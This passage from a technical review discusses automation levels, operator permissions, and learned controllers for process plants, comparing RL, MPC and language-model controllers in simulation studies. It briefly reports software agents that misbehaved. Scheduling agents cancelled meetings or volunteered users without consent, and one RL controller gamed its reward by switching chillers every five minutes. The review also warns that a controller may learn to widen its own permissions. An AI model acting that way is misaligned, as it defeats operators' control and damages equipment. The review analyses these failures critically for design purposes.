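Advisory mode, in which the learned controller only recommends actions, corresponds to level 4. Closed-loop mode, in which its outputs reach the plant without an operator approving each one, begins at level 6. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when an operator does not answer. If the operator is busy with an alarm, for example, a level 5 controller leaves the steam valve where it is, while a level 6 controller moves it.

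In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided work into sensing, analysis, decision and action, each of which can have its own level of automation. On the distillation column, analysers might collect readings, a program might estimate purity between them, an operator might pick the steam setpoint and a PID loop might move the valve. Everything except the decision is highly automated in this design. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge it first by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

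An experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) gives some support for treating the functions separately. Participants benefited most from automation when the computer carried out actions for them, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, those who had left the actions to the computer recovered less well.

In *Autonomous systems* (2018), Gamer and Isaksson proposed six levels of autonomy for industry, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Both work for ABB, which makes control systems.

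| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs low-level automation only | Make all the larger decisions |
| 1 | Supports decisions or gives remote assistance | Decide and act |
| 2 | Takes control for limited periods on request | Set the targets and monitor |
| 3 | Takes control in certain situations and monitors its surroundings | Confirm proposed solutions or stand by to take over |
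| 4 | Has full control in certain situations and learns from past actions | Supervise at most |
| 5 | Runs everything in all situations | Can be absent |

Gamer and Isaksson write that a person is in active control at all times up to level 2, and that people have a passive role at most from level 3. Control Global's *Industrial autonomy* divides the levels at the same point for process plants, with operators in the lead up to level 2 and the system in the lead from level 3.

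### What a single number leaves out

A plant can have an automatic start-up sequence, a learned controller on one column and operators who diagnose every fault themselves. Calling the whole plant "level 3" does not show which of those decisions the machine makes. ARC Advisory Group, an industrial research firm with its own version of the levels, notes that different units of one plant are likely to be at different levels.

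A common approach is to give each plant function its own autonomy level. *The Autonomous Industrial Plant*, by Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues (2019), gave examples of each level for individual features of process operations. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, which Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer wrote for the plant-user associations WIB and NAMUR, went further, with three tables covering equipment, process and production. The tables have rows for functions such as alarm management, control-loop performance and maintenance. In the row for process control, a plant with traditional control and operators who intervene when necessary is at level 2. Adding model predictive control (MPC) raises it to level 3, and automating start-up and shutdown raises it to level 4. At level 5, the plant can also keep running when an important instrument fails, by switching to a backup sensor or another control mode.

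Separate ratings are more informative, but the numbers still depend on the scale used. POWTECH TECHNOPHARM (2026), a trade fair for the process industries, puts semi-autonomous start and stop sequences at level 2, whereas Litjens and colleagues introduce automated start-up at level 4. A manager who buys a "level 4" system should ask which scale the rating uses.

An operator who has specified exactly what a controller may do can have more control over an automated column than over one run manually, so a scale is also misleading when it implies that people must lose control as machines gain it. A rating on the scale describes what the equipment can do, but it does not determine whether the learned controller may open the steam valve past 60% while the purity analyser is out of service.

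### Permissions

Permissions settle questions of this kind. They are the operator's settings for what a controller may change, and they depend on the state of the plant. For a learned controller that moves the steam valve, a complete permission might look like this:

| Part of the permission | Setting |
|---|---|
| Variable | The steam valve; reflux stays with the operator |
| Range | 30% to 60% open |
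| Rate of change | At most 2 percentage points per step |
| Operating conditions | Normal running, with the analyser working and no pressure alarm |
| Approval | Required for every move in the first hour after a change of feed |
| Expiry | End of the shift |

In mathematical terms, a permission turns the plant's state $x$ into a set of allowed actions. If $u_{prev}$ is the valve's present position, the set is

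$$A(x)=\{u:\; l(x)\le u\le h(x),\;\; |u-u_{prev}|\le d(x)\}$$

where $l$ and $h$ are the ends of the range and $d$ is the largest move. When the operating conditions do not hold or the permission has expired, the set is empty. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, used the word "autonomy" in much this sense in 2012, for the automation of a particular function within programmed limits, according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

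Unlike an interlock, a permission restricts only the controller, so the operator in this example can still open the steam valve to 70% by hand. A permission also limits the controller's actions, not their effects. Opening the valve to 60% may be harmless at full feed but flood the column at reduced feed, so a range that does not change with the plant's state gives little protection.

### Remove, clip or ask

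Engineers can enforce a permission in several ways. One is to remove the forbidden actions before the controller chooses, which researchers call action masking. If a policy gives half of its probability to forbidden valve positions, masking sets that half to zero and doubles the probabilities of the rest. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmarks, most masking so far has involved games and grid worlds, where the actions form a short list. A valve can take any position, so engineers would have to divide its travel into steps or have the controller output a fraction $a$ between 0 and 1 and convert it with

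$$u=L+a\,(U-L)$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest positions allowed at that moment.

Another way is to let the controller propose any action and correct the proposal afterwards. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) calls this shielding, which intervenes only when a chosen action breaks a rule, and distinguishes it from masking, which filters the choices beforehand. The simplest correction is clipping, which moves a forbidden proposal to the nearest allowed value. Clipping works with any controller, including one the plant bought ready-made and cannot retrain.

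Clipping each move to its limit can spoil a combined plan, though. Suppose a controller that moves both steam and reflux proposes 6 points more steam and 2 points more reflux, because the two together keep both products pure. If each move is limited to 2 points, clipping cuts the steam increase to 2 and leaves the reflux increase at 2. On a strongly coupled column, that combination may be worse than no move at all. A controller designed with the limits included might have chosen smaller moves in the right proportion. Clipped actions also collect at the edge of the permitted range, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests aiming for a point some way inside it. In the survey's benchmarks, replacing a forbidden action with a different permitted one did better than either clipping or masking, which is a reason to test all of these methods on the plant's own simulator.

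The remaining option is for the controller to ask the operator before it acts. This makes sense for rare decisions that can wait, such as a change of feed. A controller that acts every minute and asks every time would send 60 requests an hour, ten times the average alarm rate that the EEMUA 191 guideline allows in steady running. Operators who receive that many are likely to approve them unread. The plant also changes while a request waits, so the system should check an approved action against the permission again before carrying it out, and cancel requests that are too old.

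Developers could instead leave permissions out of the control system and train the controller to respect them, by subtracting a penalty from its reward for each forbidden action. But a controller with a penalty of 10 for a forbidden move will still make it if the move brings a reward of 12. In *VAM* (2026), which applies masking to language models that play chess, the penalty is equivalent to a strict mask only when it is infinite. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) calls the penalty approach "fundamentally flawed" for learning, because a permission is a definite yes or no, while rewards vary by chance. When one number combines the two, the controller has to try a forbidden action many times to learn that it is forbidden, although the operator could have specified this directly. The controller would also need retraining whenever permissions change, and an operator who changes one in the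 middle of the night cannot wait for that.

### A valve at 55%

Suppose the steam valve stands at 55%, with the range and rate limit in the table. The range allows 30% to 60%, and the rate limit allows 53% to 57%. Both conditions must hold, so the lowest and highest permitted positions are

$$L=\max(30,\,53)=53,\qquad U=\min(60,\,57)=57$$

If the learned controller proposes 67%, clipping reduces this to 57%. If it proposes 67% again at each of the next two steps, the value rises to 59% and then to 60%, the upper limit of the range.

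Suppose the valve is still at 55% when the operator narrows the range to 58–60% because the column needs more steam. The rate limit allows only 53–57%, so $L=58$ exceeds $U=57$ and no action is permitted, not even leaving the valve at 55%.

Simple clipping code would not detect this. If it applies the range first and the rate limit second, a proposal of 67% becomes 60% and then 57%, which is outside the range. In the other order, the proposal becomes 57% and then 58%, a 3-point move that breaks the rate limit. Either way, the valve makes a forbidden move and nobody receives a warning. The code therefore has to check whether $L$ is greater than $U$ before clipping.

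When the set is empty, the fallback must act. Engineers have to decide in advance what it does and give it separate limits, because no action satisfies the existing rule. Here it could raise the valve to 57% and then to 58%, after which the learned controller can resume. Ideally, the operator's screen would also show the problem when the operator enters the new range, with a message that the valve is 3 points below the range and needs two steps to reach it.

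Rules that are each sensible can also combine to forbid every action. One engineer might write that the controller may only reduce steam when the column pressure is high, and another that it may only increase steam when the bottom of the column is cold. Both conditions can hold at once if the condenser is fouled. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe software that handles such conflicts. If the users' rules forbid every action in some state, the software forbids the state itself, along with any earlier action that could lead there. Their largest example had 2,800 states, which a computer can check one by one. A column has far too many states for that, and a disturbance can push it into a forbidden one whatever the controller did before, so the column still needs a fallback.

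### Recording what was done

In the first half of the example, the controller proposed 67% and the valve moved to 57%. A learner that stores 67% with the result makes the same mistake as the learner that attributed the effect of 8 t/h of steam to 10 t/h, and it may open the valve to 67% as soon as an operator widens the range. Here a software rule causes the difference between the proposed and actual positions, so the correct value to store is always available.

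The learner must also respect the permission when it estimates the future. In Q-learning, it values an action partly by the best action it could take next. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) restricts that search to permitted actions:

$$Q(x,u)\leftarrow Q(x,u)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma\max_{u'\in A(x')}Q(x',u')-Q(x,u)\right]$$

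Here $u$ is the action carried out. Suppose the best permitted action in the next state is worth 8 and a forbidden one seems to be worth 12. An unrestricted learner would use the 12 in its update and steer toward that state, even though the action that makes it look so valuable is forbidden. The flight controller also favors small changes from its last command, but it applies this preference only when choosing actions, not in the update. The column's 2-point limit is a strict rule, so it should apply both when choosing actions and in the update.

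Storing only the executed action causes a different problem for some learning methods. These methods adjust the policy according to how likely it was to choose the recorded action, and the policy may have given 57% a very low probability. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* found that the choice of what to record made a significant difference for some algorithms. The safest log therefore holds the proposal, the executed action and the reason for any difference, so that engineers can give each algorithm the version it needs. The learner's state should also include the permission in force, as in *VAM*. Otherwise, two identical readings from the column can lead to different results with nothing in the learner's input to explain the difference.

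### Who changes the permissions

Operators often know things that no sensor measures, for example that a pump sounds wrong or that maintenance staff are working near a valve. They need a way to restrict what a controller may do within seconds, without an engineer. Scerri and colleagues let office workers set similar restrictions on the software that managed their meetings. Some users forbade it to move meetings to lunch time, and others required it to ask before acting if they were in the office when a meeting was due. Setting permissions for a plant requires more knowledge of the equipment. Facility managers helped write the limits for a field trial on two cooling plants.

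People also forget to undo temporary changes. A range that one operator narrowed for an hour's maintenance may still be in force a week later, and a later shift may blame the controller for being sluggish. An expiry time prevents this. When the time is up, the system should ask an operator whether to restore the wider range, and keep the narrower one until someone answers.

A fixed rule can respond faster than a person. It might withdraw permission when the analyser fails or pressure rises above 1.8 bar, and restore it below 1.6 bar. The gap stops control from switching back and forth when the pressure hovers near 1.8 bar. Rules are easy to inspect and test, but they cover only the situations that someone anticipated. Engineers can also use rules to widen permissions during staged commissioning, as a new controller is shown to work well.

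The machine can also change permissions, for example when it predicts that the operator is overloaded. Help is most useful then, but the operator is also least likely to notice that the division of work has changed. Letting a machine reduce its own permissions is safer than letting it extend them, because a learned controller rewarded for production may learn to widen its own limits if it can. A sensible compromise is for the operator to set the widest permissions in advance and let the machine adjust them only within those limits.

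### When the operator does not answer

Systems with adjustable autonomy hand decisions to people and take them back. In Scerri and colleagues' system, Electric Elves, each member of a research group had a software agent that could reschedule meetings and volunteer its user for presentations. The first version learned from examples when to ask its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided alone.

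The time limit caused new problems. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralized from its examples, and a fourth postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers. Under H(5)A, for example, the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A strategy can also include a step that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. On a column, the equivalent might be to cut the feed or send the product to a holding tank.

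To choose the waiting time $T$, the agent weighs the better quality of the human's decision against the cost of delay. If $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, $p(t)$ is the probability density of an answer at time $t$ and $W(t)$ is the cost of having waited that long, the expected value of the strategy is

$$EU=\int_0^T p(t)\,[Q_H-W(t)]\,dt+\left(1-\int_0^T p(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A-W(T)]$$

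Suppose an operator is equally likely to answer in any minute, at an average rate of $\lambda$ answers per minute, and the cost of waiting rises faster and faster. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the controller should take the decision back when

$$W'(T)=\lambda\,(Q_H-Q_A)$$

In one example, an operator's decision is worth 10 and arrives after 5 minutes on average ($\lambda=0.2$ per minute), while the controller's decision is worth 6. If waiting $t$ minutes reduces the value by $0.05t^2$, the controller should act after 8 minutes without an answer. If the operator needs 10 minutes on average, the controller should act after 4, because further waiting is less likely to bring an answer. If the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate instead, no intermediate time limit is best. With the operator who averages 5 minutes, the controller should wait until the operator answers if the loss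 is below 0.8 per minute, and act at once if it is above that.

These results explain why the five-minute limit failed. It worked for decisions that the agent could make about as well as its user, but did badly when the user's judgement was much better. Users' response times also varied, from about five minutes at a desk to an hour on a handheld device. The new version chose a strategy for each situation and could never postpone a meeting more than three times. Ten people used the system heavily for seven months, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. About half of the users' meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays on their own.

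This method would be harder to apply in a control room. Scerri and colleagues assume that a user who answers is right, whereas HSE's planning figure for an operator's response to an alarm is one failure in ten. Nobody has a reliable value of $\lambda$ for an operator during an upset. A late decision can also do more harm in a plant than in meeting scheduling, because pressure in a vessel may rise during the wait. The calculation is still useful for finding decisions that cannot wait for an operator, which should go to a fixed rule or an interlock from the start.

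### Working out the level from a model of the human

Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, ask how much a machine must be allowed to do to guarantee safety when it works with a particular kind of person. They define a level of automation as the set of actions that the machine controls, which is close to a list of what it is permitted to do. Their example is a driver following another car.

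1. They start with a simulated driver, built in software that imitates human perception, memory and decisions in cycles of 50 milliseconds.
2. A learning algorithm gives this driver many sequences of situations and summarises the responses in a small table of states. With four levels of distance to the car ahead, the summary had 13 states and 52 transitions.
3. A second program treats driving as a game. The machine chooses its permitted actions, and the driver, the other car and the sensor errors may do anything that their models allow.
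4. The program searches for a strategy that keeps the cars from colliding whatever the other side does. If there is none, the designers either refine the model of the driver or allow the machine more actions, and search again.
5. They then test the strategy against the full simulated driver.

The resulting controller has three modes. It normally accepts the driver's acceleration, gives a hint when risk is low and overrides the driver when risk is high. In one recorded moment, the driver chose an acceleration of 2 and the controller clipped it to −1. In the same printed record, the applied acceleration sometimes differs from the driver's choice in the normal mode, although the rule for that mode requires them to match. The two values may come from different instants, but an operator who saw this on a screen would have good reason to doubt who was in control.

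The search in step 4 is the most useful idea for a plant because it could reveal that a permission is too narrow. If a controller is only allowed to warn, and the operator in the model sometimes ignores warnings, no strategy can guarantee that the column stays within its limits. An operator who cuts a controller's permissions out of caution may remove the only action that would have prevented an accident.

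The guarantee holds only for people who behave as the driver model predicts. No human driver took part, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied their procedure for refining the model after a failed test. They also point out that existing methods assume the machine can observe the human's mental state, which can only be estimated from signs such as gaze. An operator who oversees hundreds of control loops and has years of experience would be much harder to model with 13 states.

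### An assistant, or steadily more autonomy

People who agree on these mechanisms can still disagree about how far permissions should eventually extend. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue for keeping operators in charge. They work for RTE, which runs the French transmission grid. They think a system this large and critical needs coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanations, which for now only people can reasonably provide. But operators can no longer watch everything on dozens of screens, so the proposed assistant would turn alarms and forecasts into a list of tasks, each with a priority, the time remaining, possible actions and their expected effects. Operators could add tasks, reorder them and share them with colleagues.

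In an example from Marot and colleagues, forecasts at 7:00 show a possible overload in one area at about 9:00, with three remedies available afterwards. They also show a possible overload elsewhere at about 8:30, with only one preventive action, which the operator must take or reject within minutes. Acting now may be wasteful if the forecast is wrong, and it may weaken the other area. By 8:00 the first problem no longer appears in the simulation, so waiting was the best choice for that area. A fixed permission would handle this poorly, because the right decision depends on how far the operator trusts a forecast and what else is happening on the grid.

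Marot and colleagues mainly fear that operators who follow persuasive recommendations will lose the knowledge they need when the system fails. They therefore argue that the assistant should build operators' skill as well as save time, for instance by reporting what happened after each of the operator's actions. They accept that some tasks could be fully automated, and recommend starting with routine ones that take time and add little value. This is a design proposal, and they had not built or tested a complete assistant.

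Arguments for more autonomy start with the shortage of operators and the dangers of their work. Litjens and colleagues, from Cargill, Nobian and Shell, cite demographic change and the difficulty of finding experts in growing markets. They consider compromises on safety unacceptable and unnecessary, since the same technology can make a process more stable. At level 5 of their scale, people mostly do maintenance during planned shutdowns. In a later article also titled *Autonomous systems*, Isaksson and Gamer add that autonomy removes people from dangerous places such as underground mines, saves energy and suits remote sites. They expect some industrial uses to reach levels 4 or 5 before cars do, because plants are fenced off and their staff have safety training. Yokogawa's *symbiotic autonomy in the process industry* states that progress towards industrial autonomy "cannot be stopped".

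ABB and Yokogawa sell these systems, so their forecasts deserve some caution. In *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, ABB itself puts most industries far from level 4. The most concrete result Isaksson and Gamer report from a process plant is a one-button start-up at the Norwegian gas field Aasta Hansteen that saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to 10 hours. They attribute it to automating what the supplier and the customer had learned over years of running platforms.

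Marot and colleagues could probably accept that project, since it takes over the sort of routine work they would automate first. They disagree with advocates of autonomy about unusual situations. At levels 3 and 4, operators mostly watch, but must step in when the system meets something it cannot handle, after months with little practice. Advocates of autonomy answer that better fallbacks will make such moments rare. Marot and colleagues would rather have operators keep making real decisions every day, even though this is somewhat less efficient. An assistant does not remove the problem, because an operator who accepts every recommendation also gets little practice. Marot and colleagues propose testing operators' knowledge after they work with an assistant, as well as measuring how well the task went. The same test would suit a plant moving up the levels of autonomy.

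## Simulation studies of learned two-level controllers

Engineers can run a learned controller for thousands of hours on a model of the plant before letting it move a valve. No operator takes part in these simulations, so they test only the automatic controllers. The simulations can show whether a learned controller works better with a conventional one beneath it, and whether the pair outperforms conventional control alone.

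### Making nitrogen when electricity is cheap

An air separation unit cools air until it liquefies and then distils it. This takes a lot of electricity, but the plant can store liquid nitrogen, so it can produce more when power is cheap and draw on the tank when power is expensive. If the plant settled much faster than prices change, its controller could optimise each period separately. Bloor and colleagues explain in their survey that when the plant and prices change at similar speeds, the controller has to plan ahead, which RL is designed to do.

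Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay (2025), in *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling*, trained two controllers on a model of a nitrogen plant. One acted on the plant directly. Every 15 minutes it set the air flow through the main compressor, the share of air going to a turbine, the split of nitrogen at the top of the column and a drain flow. The other chose only a setpoint for nitrogen production, and an MPC with a linear model of the plant worked out the moves. Both received the same inputs, including electricity prices for the next 12 hours, and the same reward:

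$$r_t=-p_t\,(P_{comp}+P_{liq}-P_{tur})\,\Delta t-\text{penalties}$$

Here $p_t$ is the electricity price, and the $P$ terms are the power that the compressor and liquefier use and the power that the turbine generates. The penalties applied when impurity exceeded 1,500 parts per million, when the temperature difference across a key heat exchanger was outside the range of 2 to 5 K, or when the tank level was outside its limits. The tank also had to end the day half full, to leave enough for the following days.

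| | RL acts on the plant | RL gives a setpoint to MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per step | 4 | 1 |
| Training needed | Nearly 7,000 steps (73 simulated days) | About 4,000 steps (42 simulated days) |
| Impurity | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Temperature difference | Below the lower limit at hour 20 | Within the limits |
| Tank at the end of the day | Far from the target | Closer, but still off target |

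Bloor and colleagues call the two controllers' economic performance "comparable" but give no cost for either. Raw costs could be misleading anyway, because if a controller leaves too little nitrogen in the tank, the plant has only postponed some of its electricity costs. Bloor and colleagues also cite an earlier predictive controller without RL that cut costs by 8% compared with steady operation. They did not test it or any other conventional scheme, so their study shows the effect of adding MPC to RL but not whether the combination outperforms MPC alone.

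### Why the lower level helped

With an MPC below it, the learned controller had much less to explore. With ten values to try for each action, the direct controller would have 10,000 combinations to test in each state, and the two-level controller would have only ten. The MPC also had a model of the plant's limits from the start, so it usually turned a poor production setpoint into moves that stayed within them, whereas the direct controller had to learn the limits from penalties.

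This protection did not extend to the tank target. The amount in the tank at the end depends on a whole day of production, and only the upper level of the two-level controller planned that far ahead. The direct controller produced cautiously for the first ten hours and never built up enough stock. The two-level controller built up stock earlier and came closer to the target. Some of its responses were more aggressive than necessary, which Bloor and colleagues attribute to the tuning of the MPC.

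Using the MPC also requires somebody to supply its model. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* makes the general point that a learner combined with an optimiser needs whatever information the optimiser needs.

The simulated day was also easy in other ways. The price forecast was perfect, the sensors never failed and the equipment did not age. Nobody held the compressor at a fixed flow for maintenance, though doing so would have changed how the plant responded to every production setpoint.

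Other studies divide the work differently. In *A Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of Bitumen Recovery Rate*, Shafi, Velswamy and colleagues use RL at both levels of control for a vessel that separates bitumen from oil sands. The upper controller chooses the height of the boundary between two layers in the vessel, and the lower one adjusts a flow to hold it there. *Composite-Gradient Learning for Shared Control Authority* (2026) reverses the nitrogen plant's arrangement, with MPC making the slow decisions and RL the fast ones. The fast controller is learned in both designs, so each needs a separate fallback.

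### A network that retunes PID loops

The upper level can also adjust the loops' tuning rather than their setpoints. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Plantwide Control* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a neural network continually sets the gains of three PID loops on a simulated plant with a reactor and a distillation column. A recycle stream carries disturbances from the column back to the reactor. The test included two setpoint changes and a disturbance, and the score was the accumulated squared error in the purity of the column's top product.

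| Controller | Error |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear MPC | 0.017 |
| PID with gains from the network | 0.033 |
| PID with fixed gains from relay tuning | 0.035 |
| PID with fixed gains from a numerical search | 0.044 |

Relay tuning, a standard method, makes the plant oscillate slightly and calculates the gains from its response. The network did only 6% better than relay tuning, a margin that an engineer might close by tuning the gains by hand. The numerical search was a weak baseline because its very high integral gain made the plant oscillate. Nonlinear MPC halved the error by using the reactor's jacket temperature as well as the column's reflux to correct the purity. The network could not do this because each PID loop kept its own actuator. A conventional lower level narrows the search for a learned controller, but it can exclude the best solution.

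Bloor and colleagues also tested the controllers on degraded equipment, which few of these studies do. They weakened the catalyst and fouled the cooling jacket in the simulator without updating the MPC's model. As the catalyst weakened, the MPC's error rose, while the PID schemes held steady until the damage was severe. This robustness probably came from ordinary feedback, since loops with fixed gains were steady too, although Bloor and colleagues present it as an advantage of the learned controller. The MPC's error would presumably have risen less if engineers had kept its model up to date.

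Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) applied the same design to a single reactor in a companion study, *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, which shows how the design can fail. On setpoints mostly within the training range, the network with PID scored −1.33, a fixed PID controller −1.77 and RL without PID −2.08, where 0 would be perfect. They had tuned the fixed controller on the same training setpoints, and they call the benefit of the network with PID over the fixed controller marginal.

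The next test set the target product concentration close to the reactor's maximum. Heating the reactor raises the concentration only up to a certain temperature. Beyond that, a second reaction destroys the product faster than the first makes it, so a controller that adds heat to correct a low concentration lowers it further. Both the fixed controller and the network kept a large positive gain and became unstable, scoring −6.81 and −4.04 respectively. After further training that covered this region, the network lowered its gain and scored −2.07.

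An operator could cause the same failure by typing in a slightly higher setpoint. Permissions for this kind of controller should therefore limit the setpoints it accepts as well as the valve movements it makes, and the loops need fixed gains to fall back on.

### Slow and fast decisions in a cooling plant

In large cooling plants, operators can change the temperature of the chilled water every few minutes, but they switch the chillers on and off only every few hours, because frequent starts waste energy and wear out the machines. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) gave these decisions to separate learned controllers. The upper controller switches two chillers on or off and chooses how long, from 5 minutes to 4 hours, the lower one will then adjust the water temperature.

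For comparison, they trained a single RL controller to make all the decisions, with a reward for sharing the work evenly between the chillers. If $p_i$ is chiller $i$'s share of the total running time, the evenness of two chillers is

$$h=-\frac{1}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}p_i\log p_i$$

This is 0 if only one chiller has run and 1 if both have run equally long. The reward for evenness was $30h^5$ per 5-minute step, while the reward for saving power could not exceed 4. A controller that sensibly ran one chiller for the first four hours would forgo up to 30 points on each of 48 steps, or up to 1,440 in total. The single controller avoided this loss by switching the chillers on and off every five minutes, which would damage real machines. It earned a higher total reward than the two-level controller but was much worse by any standard an operator would apply.

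The two-level controller ran each chiller for hours at a time. It used 10% less energy than the single controller and 17% less than a conventional rule that started and stopped chillers based on the building's temperature. The rule was a weak baseline, though, because it kept the water at a fixed 41°F and could respond to a change in load only by switching chillers on or off.

Wong and colleagues credit the hierarchy with making elaborate rewards unnecessary. But the upper controller can still choose short periods, and rapid switching still earns a higher reward, so with more training it might learn to switch rapidly too. A minimum running time in the permissions would prevent this. When they limited the upper controller to acting once an hour, it could not switch rapidly, but it sometimes ran no chiller at all and let the building overheat. They did not test the single controller with such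 a limit, so the benefit of the second level remains uncertain.

The simulator had been checked against data from real facilities, and the study covers wear in more detail than most. In the simulations, however, the heat load varied in smooth waves, no chiller broke down, and no operator took one out of service. The experiments used about 14 million processor-core hours, while the single-reactor network described above trained in ten minutes on a laptop.

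### Learning from records of past start-ups

Many plants have no simulator good enough for training, but they have years of records. In offline RL, a controller learns from a fixed set of records, without experimenting on the plant. This is attractive for start-ups and grade changes (switches from one product specification to another), because operators still do much of this work by hand.

The main difficulty is that records show the results only of actions somebody took. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) studied this on a simulated polymer reactor with 100 recorded start-ups. In all of them the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, which is less than 4% of the 280 to 400 K range available to a controller. Predictions for the rest of the range are guesses, and some are far too high. A controller that picks the action with the highest prediction will tend to pick one of these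 overestimated actions.

HOFLON tries to prevent this in three steps.

1. For every recorded moment, it adds up the rewards that followed, counting each half-hour step at 90% of the one before. A model made of decision trees learns to predict this total, $\hat Q(s,a)$, from the plant's state $s$ and the action $a$.
2. A neural network learns to compress each recorded pair of state and action into four numbers and to reconstruct it. Reconstruction works badly for unfamiliar pairs, so its error $\phi(s,a)$ serves as a measure of unfamiliarity.
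3. During a new start-up, an optimiser searches every half hour for the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[\hat Q(s,a)-\lambda_1\phi(s,a)-\lambda_2\lVert a-a_{prev}\rVert^2\right]$$

The last term discourages large changes from the previous action. The prediction assumes that the plant returns to its old practice after this one action. But the controller chooses again at every step, so it can combine good actions from different start-ups. HOFLON's reward averaged 13,044 over 100 simulated start-ups, compared with 10,135 for the recorded runs and 10,583 for a standard offline RL method that stays closer to the records.

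On a simulated paper machine changing to a much heavier paper, HOFLON reduced the errors in ash content and moisture by 11% and 23% compared with the records, but increased the error in the paper's weight by 39%. The published table lists the reactor's rewards again for the paper machine, so only these tracking errors are informative. The reactor was also the easier case, because the controller had access to internal quantities, such as the concentration of reactive molecules, that a real plant would rarely measure.

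Durkin and colleagues suggest that their method could outperform expert operators, but all their records came from simple automatic controllers rather than operators. They set the controllers' gains at random to between 30% and 100% of a base value, so many of the runs were slow by design. They did not include a well-tuned conventional controller in the comparison, although they cite polyethylene plants where MPC made grade changes 25–50% faster.

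Real operators' records would also be harder to learn from. If an operator cuts the feed because a pump sounds wrong, the records show an unusual action after ordinary readings. A plant that starts up once a year would also need a century to collect 100 examples of start-ups. Grade changes are more promising because some plants make them often.

### How much caution the records require

In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) examined whether HOFLON's penalty for unfamiliar actions works as intended. Without the penalty, 4 of 15 simulated start-ups failed. At one typical moment, the penalty varied by only 0.024 across all possible actions, while the predicted reward varied by 247, so the penalty could hardly outweigh a false prediction. The penalty still mattered because the decision-tree model often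 gave several actions nearly the same score, and the penalty then decided between them.

They replaced both learned models with a single Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted reward $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. Their controller chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\mu-\kappa\sigma$$

apart from the same small penalty on large moves. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 4, and an unfamiliar one has 1,100 with an uncertainty of 100. With $\kappa=0$ the controller picks the unfamiliar action. With $\kappa=3$ the values become 988 and 800, and it picks the familiar one. In the simulations, 13 of 15 start-ups failed with $\kappa=0$ and none with $\kappa=3$. The worst run scored 13,398, compared with 12,411 for the original HOFLON.

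Caution can also keep a controller from reaching its target. A version with a different Gaussian process needed the same high $\kappa$ to stay near the recorded data, and with that value it settled 2 K from the temperature setpoint. An operator would probably notice and correct such an offset, but the method cannot account for the correction. The uncertainty could be more useful if the controller requested the operator's input or switched to the fallback when uncertainty was high, instead of always choosing the best action it can find.

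### Results against well-tuned controllers

Rosenthal tuned the baselines more carefully than most, choosing the PID settings in a competition between tuning methods and trying a wide range of weights for the MPC. When the column had to move to new targets away from its usual operating point, the MPC with a language model setting its targets had at most about 36% of the accumulated error of the MPC alone. When the feed changed and the column had to hold its existing targets, adding the language model made the error about ten times larger. Rosenthal concludes that MPC should handle routine regulation and that a language model should be used only when the plant needs new targets.

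He also tested a safety check that simulates each proposal for 30 minutes and blocks it if the column would break any of nine limits. At one operating point, the check cut the worst accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.77. But in a larger test, 534 of the 590 interventions occurred because the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so even normal operation counted as a violation. Operators would soon learn to ignore such a check. The check also made its predictions with an exact copy of the simulated column, and no real plant has an exact model of itself.

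Two other studies from 2026 report gains over conventional methods on reactor models. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RL finds a combination of measurements and valve position that a simple controller can hold constant to keep the plant near its economic optimum. This combination scored −0.84, better than the −3.23 for tracking a calculated optimal temperature. An existing method for finding such combinations scored −0.90, so most of the gain came from the control structure rather than RL.

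In *GP-RL-MPC* (2026), adding a learned estimate of long-term value to an MPC made it follow changing setpoints more closely and reduced lasting offsets. The controllers received the future setpoints and noise-free measurements of every reactor state. Industrial MPC normally corrects lasting offsets already, so plant engineers should compare the learned version with an MPC that does this.

### What engineers can settle before touching a plant

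Simulators are best at exposing bad designs. A single run can show that a reward encourages rapid switching or that a loop becomes unstable near its maximum, but it takes many more to show that failures are rare. Even if Chan and colleagues' 15 successful start-ups were independent, they would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure, and the result would still cover only the conditions in the simulator.

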